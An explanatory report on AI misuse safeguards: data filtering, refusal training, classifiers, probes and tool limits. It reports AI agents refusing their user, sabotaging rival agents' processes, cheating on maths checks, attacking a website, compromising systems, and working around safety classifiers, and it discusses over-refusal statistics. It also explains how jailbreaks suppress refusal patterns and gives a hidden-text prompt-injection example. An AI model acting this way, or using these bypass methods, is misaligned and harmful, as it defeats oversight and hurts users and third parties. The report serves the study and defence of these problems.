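
The best-known failure of filtering comes from gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources.

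Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the larger gpt-oss model, for which OpenAI had halved the biology data, with o4-mini, for which it hadn't. The two performed similarly on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the reduction had worked. It did about as well, so the team concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

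This is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. Halving the data on a subject still leaves a lot to learn from, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove nearly all of the target material. The two OpenAI models also differed in more than their data. And the comparison focused on the reduced biology data, so it doesn't show how well the separate filters for hazardous content worked.

Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that how well filtering works depends heavily on how a developer does it. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. Without those details, outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

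## Training the model to refuse

Developers can't filter out everything dangerous without also removing knowledge that honest users need. They therefore train models to refuse some requests the models could otherwise answer. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers usually combine examples of good behaviour, feedback from people, and feedback from other AI models.

### How a model learns to refuse

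Suppose someone asks a chat model which cleaning products they should never mix. This is a sensible safety question, but it resembles a request for help making poisonous gas. A base model might respond with another question about cleaning, since web pages often list several questions in a row.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In one example, someone asks about cleaning products, and the answer lists the dangerous combinations, with a warning that they give off toxic gas and advice to open a window. In another, someone asks how to fill a room with the gas, and the answer is a polite refusal. The developer needs both kinds of example because the model could learn to refuse the whole subject if every example about cleaning products and gas ended in a refusal.

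The next step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to the cleaning question. One refuses, one gives the warning, and one goes on to explain which amounts produce the most gas. People rank the answers, and the developer uses many rankings to train a second model that predicts how people would score an answer. A training program then adjusts the chat model's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely.

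The results depend on the people who rank the answers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes human feedback as sometimes inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. A rater who knows no chemistry may prefer the refusal because it looks safe, or may not notice that the third answer goes too far. Researchers have tried to correct for this by detecting misleading patterns in the ratings and by giving raters tools to find errors.

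An AI model can also do the rating, using written principles. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI. The method needs much less human labour, and a developer who changes a principle can have all the answers rated again. But if the rating model misapplies a principle, the chat model learns the same mistake.

In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, a chat model learns to reason about the written policy. The developer first shows a model the policy and has it write out its reasoning before each answer. The developer then trains the chat model on this reasoning without showing it the policy, so that it learns the rules and how to apply them. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply with the policy. For the cleaning question, the model might reason that the policy allows safety warnings but forbids help with producing toxic gas, and that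 this request is for a safety warning.

This should help with requests that are unlike any training example. If the user adds that the question is for a thriller in which the villain uses the gas, the rule about the level of detail still applies.

### Why trained refusals fail

Refusal training changes when a model uses its knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum describes current methods as changing surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities. A jailbreak therefore only has to present the request in a form that doesn't trigger a refusal, for example by rewording it, splitting it into steps or placing it in an unusual context. Someone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

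Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they devise attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. This has improved models, but Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public were invited to try prompt injections and succeeded over 60,000 times.

The weakness comes partly from how models represent refusal internally. Earlier researchers compared a model's internal numbers for harmful and harmless requests and found that much of the difference follows a single pattern, which they called the refusal direction. Strengthening this pattern made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made the model answer harmful ones.

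Later studies found that several patterns contribute to refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested four models and found that suppressing one pattern was still enough to disable refusal, so the others did not serve as backups. They also examined six kinds of jailbreak, including some that disguise the request and some that a program optimises. All six weakened the same pattern, by up to 83%.

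Patching one jailbreak at a time works poorly, partly because jailbreaks that look completely different to a person can succeed for the same reason inside the model. Coalson and Hong call a model that fails this way "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out.

### Training several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong propose "fail-closed" alignment, in which refusal keeps working even if part of its mechanism fails. They train the model in ten rounds. In each round, they identify a pattern the model relies on to refuse, suppress it along with the patterns from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. This forces the model to develop another way of refusing. After the last round, they stop suppressing the patterns, so the model can use all of them.

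A model trained only in this way could succeed by refusing everything. The program therefore also penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless requests. It minimises

L = L_refuse + λ × L_harmless

where L_refuse is high if the model is unlikely to refuse harmful requests while the patterns are suppressed, and L_harmless measures how far its predictions on harmless requests have moved from those of the original model. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the second term counts. The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that merely sounded harmful. Coalson and Hong had each model write its own example answers, because training on another model's answers worked less well. They suspect that a model trained on borrowed answers picks up their style instead of a new way to refuse.

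The method was tested on five open-weight models that had already been trained to refuse. The table shows the average success rate across the six kinds of jailbreak, and how often the models answered harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Jailbreak success before | Jailbreak success after | Borderline harmless requests answered before | Borderline harmless requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
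| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Across the five models, average jailbreak success fell from about 28% to 1.6%, while scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by about half a percentage point. Three of the four older training methods that Coalson and Hong tested did clearly worse against jailbreaks. The fourth, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal numbers during training so that it learns to resist the disturbance. With this method, 2.1% of jailbreaks succeeded, and the difference from 1.6% could be due to chance.

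The test was fairly demanding, since three of the six attacks adapted to each defended model. However, one kind of jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the larger Gemma model, where two of the older defenses blocked it completely. A model with several ways to refuse can still fail to refuse some disguised requests.

Coalson and Hong also checked whether the new mechanisms were independent. In the Llama 3 model, they suppressed all ten patterns that the program had found, and the model still answered only 1% of harmful requests. They then trained a comparison model, suppressing only the newest pattern in each round. When they suppressed all ten patterns in that model, it answered 97%. The comparison model had also learned several patterns, but they didn't work as backups for one another.

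How the final model refuses is less clear. Only the first five patterns were noticeably active when it received harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds produced some other mechanism, which their search for simple patterns can't detect. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not carry over to leading models.

### Refusing too much

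Over-refusal means that a model declines requests it should answer. Researchers usually measure it with harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. The borderline figures in the table are based on XSTest, a collection that contains many such requests.

Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the older methods. This average gives equal weight to the borderline requests in XSTest and a set of ordinary requests, which the models almost always answered. On XSTest alone, the average fell from about 92% before the training to about 80% after it. Most people would hardly notice this change, but it might be noticeable to toxicologists or security engineers, whose work can involve borderline requests.

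Even these figures are rough. The researchers tested each model on only 50 XSTest requests, so one answer changes the result by two percentage points. They had also trained the models on 200 other XSTest requests, which may have made the test easier than unfamiliar borderline questions would be.

A low jailbreak success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, because a model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken. One of the older methods reduced jailbreak success on Llama 3 from 10.9% to 3.0%, but it also cut the model's answer rate on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, from 98% to 18%.

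Developers can partly choose the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Coalson and Hong varied λ on the smaller Gemma model. With λ at zero, training did nothing to preserve answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the model answered just 41% of harmless requests. With λ at 2, it answered 94.5%, and jailbreak success rose to 1.8%. Most of the over-refusal at zero therefore added very little protection, at least against these attacks.

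Researchers often count refusals by searching replies for typical phrases, as Coalson and Hong did. This method counts a vague and useless reply as an answer. It can also count a good reply as a refusal if the reply politely leaves out one dangerous detail.

Such partial answers have become more important as developers move away from flat refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give what it calls safe completions. This training is based on whether the content of the answer is safe, rather than on whether the request should be answered or refused.

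Suppose the person with the cleaning question now asks how much gas a certain mixture would produce in a small bathroom. They may be a parent who has just had an accident, or they may want to hurt someone. A flat refusal could leave the parent without urgent advice. The model can give a safe partial answer without knowing the person's purpose. It can tell them to leave the room, let in fresh air and call a poison centre, and describe the symptoms to watch for, without calculating how to produce more gas.

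Partial answers have drawbacks too. Someone might collect harmless-looking pieces from many conversations and combine them. An honest user might not realise that the model left something out, unless the answer makes this clear. Partial answers are also harder to evaluate, since a grader has to judge how useful and how dangerous each one is.

### Could misuse training make agents behave badly?

Over-refusal makes a chat model less useful. More seriously, heavy training against misuse might make AI agents act against their own users. In November 2026, simeon_c (2026) argued in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that”* that an incident earlier that month was a direct result of such training.

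The essay describes an incident in which an AI system in effect refused the author's cofounder, known as Davidad. The author regarded this as misaligned behaviour, meaning that the system pursued something other than what its user wanted. The essay's title alludes to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer refuses to let an astronaut back on board. The essay doesn't identify the model, give its instructions or list its actions, and the cause it suggests is the author's interpretation.

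According to this argument, no human could resist endless, skilful manipulation as well as a heavily trained model does, and a person who came close would probably have to be paranoid. Training may produce something similar in models, a kind of local "trauma" around forbidden subjects. An agent working on a legitimate task related to one of those subjects might then distrust its user, protect itself or try to gain power.

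"Trauma" and "paranoia" are metaphors here, but the argument is testable. If it is right, misaligned behaviour should become more common as a task gets closer to a forbidden subject. Research on fine-tuning makes it somewhat plausible that narrow training could have such side effects. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were trained to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. However, that training rewarded harmful behaviour, whereas refusal training rewards declining to do harm, so the experiment doesn't show that refusal training has a similar effect.

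Ordinary over-refusal is a simpler explanation, because it doesn't assume that the agent wanted to protect itself. An agent that mistakes legitimate security work for an attack may stop halfway or decline further instructions, and its user could easily see this as defiance. The safeguards would still be responsible, but the remedy would be better training on borderline cases.

Agents also behave badly on tasks that have little to do with misuse. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several agents access to the same computer system. It told each agent to convert the same program into a different programming language, but didn't mention the other agents. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents had concluded that their rivals were sabotaging them and began shutting down one another's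 processes. Conflicting instructions were enough to produce something that looked like paranoia. The agents had presumably had refusal training too, so it may have contributed, but converting a program is unlikely to be a task they were trained to refuse.

Reinforcement learning on other tasks is another possible cause. According to *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidad has held that training on written principles makes models good, while large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers makes them bad. Rewarding an agent for passing a check also rewards tricks that pass the check without doing the task. This would fit a case Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*, in which a group of Google DeepMind agents began to cheat while solving maths problems.

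The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with part of Davidad's theory on the same podcast. He points out that Anthropic's Claude models, which are trained on written principles, have behaved badly too. He also discusses a model that spent days running groups of agents against a major website. In his view, if anyone had asked the model whether this served its user, it would have answered no within seconds, but it didn't check before acting. A model can fail in this way without any special fear of forbidden subjects.

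We can't tell from an agent's written reasoning which explanation is right. Newport points out in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that several studies have found that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached their answer. So an agent that writes suspicious comments about its user may be acting for some other reason.

Two proposed experiments could provide better evidence. One would give agents a series of tasks, from work close to cybersecurity to work clearly unrelated to it, and measure how often they act against the user. On its own, this wouldn't identify the cause, because security tasks also tend to involve powerful tools and breaking into things. The other would compare models with different amounts of refusal training, testing each with content filters that range from none to very strict. This design is more informative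 because it changes the suspected cause while keeping the tasks the same.

Some evidence already counts against the theory. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards when the models compromised Hugging Face's systems. They may still have had earlier refusal training, but the case shows that reducing safeguards doesn't reliably prevent this kind of behaviour. The author also notes that many recent incidents involved cybersecurity, which may be partly because developers test and monitor their agents most closely in that area.

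Even so, the author tentatively recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards, including content filters. The author accepts that this would help unskilled attackers, but argues that skilled ones already get around the safeguards and that defenders would get useful tools faster. As one test, the author proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks involved hosted models, and would remove the safeguards built into the models if the share were above half. But before removing safeguards, a developer would need to know how many attacks they had prevented, and this estimate would only count attacks that happened.

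For biology, the author would remove the safeguards trained into the model but keep the separate classifiers. This assumes that a classifier affects the model's behaviour less than refusal training does, which the author isn't sure of. When a classifier stops an agent in the middle of a task, it also ends that run, and the author suspects that this alone could encourage agents to protect themselves.

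## Screening requests and answers with classifiers

A provider can correct a classifier far more easily than it can correct refusal training, but it has to pay to screen all its traffic, and users have to put up with the classifier's mistakes.

### Prompts, trained models and probes

The simplest method is a prompted classifier. The provider gives a language model a request or answer and asks whether it is harmful. This needs no training data, and the provider can change the rules by rewriting the prompt. But a second model has to read everything, which can double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the one answering users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a smaller model costs less but may be less accurate.

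A trained classifier is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned for this one task. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma models range from 2 billion to 27 billion. A trained classifier takes longer to develop than a prompt, but it usually costs less to run, and it can score an answer while the main model is still writing it.

A probe is a small classifier that calculates how likely content is to be harmful from the model's internal numbers, called activations, rather than from the text itself. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Its main drawback is that developers generally have to retrain it for every new version of the model, because each version has its own activations.

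### How a probe calculates its score

The simplest kind is a linear probe, which uses the formula

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the current token, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation, that the probe learns in training. A large positive weight means a high activation counts as evidence of harm, and a negative weight means it counts as evidence against harm. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The number b shifts the total up or down, so it determines the score when the activations give no evidence either way. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any total into a score between 0 and 1.

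Suppose a model has only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5. The probe has learned the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and b is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. If the first activation dropped to 0, the total would be −2 and the score 0.12.

Real models have thousands of activations in every layer, but the calculation is still tiny. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

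Because a single token can score high by accident, Cunningham's team averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and used a running average once the probe was in operation. One high score then has little effect on the average, but a harmful passage still raises it.

They also had to deal with labels that covered a whole exchange. Two answers might begin with the same paragraph on laboratory safety before one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared paragraph, because that paragraph appears once with each label. The team instead gave the most weight during training to the tokens with the highest scores. Training then did not penalize the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score, but did penalize it heavily for a confident false alarm. The two changes worked better together than either did alone.

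### Training a classifier from written rules

Few people ask for help with chemical weapons, so a developer can't collect enough real examples to train a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write the examples instead. Their method starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One such list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

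A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover the listed categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developer makes more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses a third model to invent new attacks. The developer also adds a large collection of harmless requests and answers from other sources to teach the classifier what ordinary use looks like.

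The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to react to the subject or to a single word. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not recipes for mustard gas.

If a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new training data without waiting for real cases. Sharma's team found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting all generally made the classifiers harder to evade. But artificial examples can differ from what people type, and Cunningham's team suggest that data closer to real traffic would produce better classifiers.

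### Stopping an answer partway through

Chat services show an answer as the model writes it, and users would find the service slow if a classifier had to wait for the complete answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their answer classifier to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the prediction rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The system can't take back text that the user has already seen. With a high threshold, some harmful detail may appear before the score crosses it, but lowering the threshold will cut off more harmless answers. A later drop in the score can't restore an answer that the system has already stopped, so the team gradually shifted the training towards the highest score so far.

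The surrounding software also has to act on the score immediately. During testing, a programming error let people receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to this error.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first prototype had one classifier for requests and another for answers. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a product.

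The team then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. They tested the new version on about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The team had selected attempts that worked on a model without refusal training, so the 86% doesn't describe ordinary harmful requests.

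The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people was unusable, and the team tested the usable version mainly with automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system, and one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak within a week.

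### Judging the request and answer together

Further testing found that the separate classifiers could miss harm that was apparent only when the request and answer were read together. Attacks that exploit this weakness often make the model less capable. Two that Cunningham and colleagues examined reduced its score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. They worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

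The team replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then judges the answer in light of that request as the model writes it. This works better because an answer that looks innocent on its own may be plainly harmful as a reply to a particular question. But a fairly large classifier now had to read the answers too, so screening took about 50% more compute than before.

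### What a cascade costs

To save compute, the team built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier doesn't refuse anything, so it can flag harmless exchanges quite often without annoying users.

Running the first stage on all traffic costs about 33% as much as running the second stage on all traffic. The first stage escalates about 10% of traffic to the second, which adds another 10% of that baseline cost. The cascade therefore costs about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's cost.

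The whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The saving was larger than calculated because the team had also switched to newer models and improved the software.

The first stage uses most of the screening compute, so escalating less traffic hardly helps. Even with no escalation, compute would only fall from 0.43 to 0.33. Using a probe as the first stage would save far more, because a probe needs almost no compute. In the final design, a probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so screening uses roughly 0.055 on the same scale. That is about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham's team report.

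A cascade doesn't give the full benefit of defence in depth, because the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the first classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the whole system can't catch more than 95%, however good the second classifier is. The team therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

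### Adding a probe

The probe saves money and also helps the system judge exchanges. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, it performed almost as well as the small trained classifier used as the second stage. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone, so the final system combines both scores when it judges an escalated exchange.

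Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that probes are harder to fool because attackers can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its activations. That is plausible, but a probe depends on its training examples. The paper's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the trained classifiers did.

The team paid people to attack each of the four designs with eight questions about weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

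| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
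| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run one of its large models, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The vulnerability counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one is a good result but might have happened by chance. The evidence for judging requests and answers together is stronger. The three designs that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, where the first design's rate would have produced about 19. This comparison is still imperfect, because the protected models, questions and payments to participants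 varied.

Participants in such a programme can also miss universal jailbreaks that exist. None of them found one that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic, starting in December 2025, in which the system scored requests without acting on the scores. Anthropic compares this rate with the 0.38 percentage points reported in the 2025 paper and calls it an 87% drop. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

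### Why most flags can be false

The 0.05% is the share of all requests, harmful and harmless, that the system would have refused. It doesn't measure how many of those refusals were correct, which depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are.

If a provider receives 10 million requests a day and flags 0.05% of them, it flags 5,000. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the provider receives 100 harmful requests a day. If the system catches 95 of these, the other 4,905 flags, about 98% of the total, are false, even though the system wrongly flags fewer than one harmless request in 2,000.

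The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (share of requests that are harmful × share of those caught) / share of requests flagged

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests while flagging 0.05% of all requests, then only 1.9% of its flags are correct: (0.00001 × 0.95)/0.0005 = 0.019. At the same overall flag rate, catching every harmful request would raise this only to 2%, and at least one request in 4,000 would have to be harmful for half the flags to be correct.

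A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it. A provider that closed accounts after one flag would mostly punish honest users, so it needs to look at an account's wider behaviour first.

A low average rate of false flags can also hide a high rate for a few people. Suppose 1% of the 10 million requests are about biology and all the false flags are on those requests. The system would then wrongly flag 4,905 of 100,000 biology requests, or about one in 20. A biologist who asked 20 questions a day would be blocked about once a day, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

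### False positives in a released model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the general-access version of a model that it also offers to selected organisations, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. It gave Fable 5 a large "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic says many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

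Fable 5's classifier at first blocked almost all biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose this over delaying the release by weeks or months, so that people could use the model for other subjects while researchers improved the classifier. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users with harmless questions could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

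Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer requests went to the weaker model for biology reasons. People can now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons much more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so Fable 5 is still unsuitable for professional biology research.

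Correcting a classifier can also make it flag more harmless requests. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could reproduce the results Amazon had reported from Fable 5. If so, the correction disrupted ordinary programmers' work but did little to stop attackers, who could use those models instead.

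*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow, monitor or block each cybersecurity request. Monitoring suits ambiguous requests because a user whose harmless request is flagged loses some privacy but can keep working.

### Which harms the classifiers cover

Developers build their most heavily tested classifiers for a few severe harms. Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. They also cover distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and building cutting-edge AI, which have more to do with protecting AI technology.

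Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes additional safeguards for high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's biology safeguards. Its cybersecurity classifiers allow users to search source code for weaknesses. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

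The card evaluates how the model itself responds on subjects such as child safety, suicide and elections. Those responses depend heavily on refusal training and the system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

The card also reports that Anthropic, while monitoring its own staff's use of the model, found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers to finish its task. A capable agent may try to bypass a classifier that wrongly blocks its work, even when the user is not malicious.

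### How other developers screen for misuse

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. The first checks whether an exchange is about biology at all, and if it is, a more compute-intensive classifier judges the content. Cunningham's team point out that their own first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a jailbreak attempt, but a topic filter will send everything about biology to the second stage, including a student's homework.

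Google has put probes that detect cybersecurity misuse into the public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that screen requests but not answers. They found that the hardest part was handling very long inputs, such as whole codebases.

A basic linear probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. In one test, this probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. Probes that used the highest individual scores caught nearly all of them, but some wrongly flagged between 44% and 82% of harmless long inputs, because a probe has more chances to make a mistake in a long text. The researchers settled on a probe that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

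The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that the team prompted to act as a classifier.

| Type of input | Error measured | Probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity requests | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless cybersecurity conversations | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
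| Harmless very long inputs | Wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Very long inputs with a harmful request | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Which method is better depends on the type of input. A developer who tested only short requests and known jailbreaks would choose the probe and might not discover how often it misses new jailbreaks.

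Kramár and colleagues combined the two methods in a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends only the cases in between to Gemini. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can't refuse anything without a second check. The cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini and made fewer errors than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. When choosing the thresholds, the team counted a false flag on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

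Probes may have become more accurate since then. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. This probe keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score for each token also reflects what came before. The team divided agents' work sessions into chunks, each containing a single request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions teaches the probe which parts of a session are harmful, so it can flag a harmful request and still let a harmless reply through.

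The team set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, while Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to do the same job, caught 72.7%. The probe wrongly flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%).

This comparison somewhat favours the probe, because an AI judge produced both its training labels and the test labels. The probe had therefore learned that judge's standard for harm, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy. The probe's advantage also nearly disappeared on single requests outside a work session, where it caught 78.7% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, compared with 75.5% and 2.9% for Kimi K3.

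Even a tiny calculation can slow a service, because the system has to hold back each token until its score arrives. With the probe on one of the four chips that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8% when 64 people used the model at once, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth chip cut the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more chips.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made on Beam. The share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the agent had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours in the test, at least one successful attack went unflagged.

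## Limiting what an AI agent can do with its tools

An operator can also restrict which tools an AI agent uses and what the agent does with them. Unlike a classifier, which can only stop harm it recognises, these limits work even when nobody has noticed an attack.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it can't send an e-mail or move money by itself. The developer gives it a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as the name of the e-mail tool followed by a recipient, a subject and a message. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another request or tells the user it has finished.

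Because this software runs the tools, it can check each request and block it. The check can be a fixed rule, such as a maximum payment, that persuasive wording cannot change.

Tool results are harder to control. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any e-mail or web page a tool retrieves all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where an e-mail begins and ends, but nothing forces the model to respect them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its text while treating another part only as data. Databases had a similar weakness, which let people run commands by typing them into web forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately,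 but a language model has no separate channel for data.

Suppose a recipe website contains white text on a white background, asking any AI system that summarises the page to mention that the cook's cat is called Biscuit. A user asks an agent for the ingredients, and the agent also gives the cat's name. This is a harmless prompt injection. If the agent could also send e-mail, the hidden text could instead ask it to send the user's private messages to someone else.

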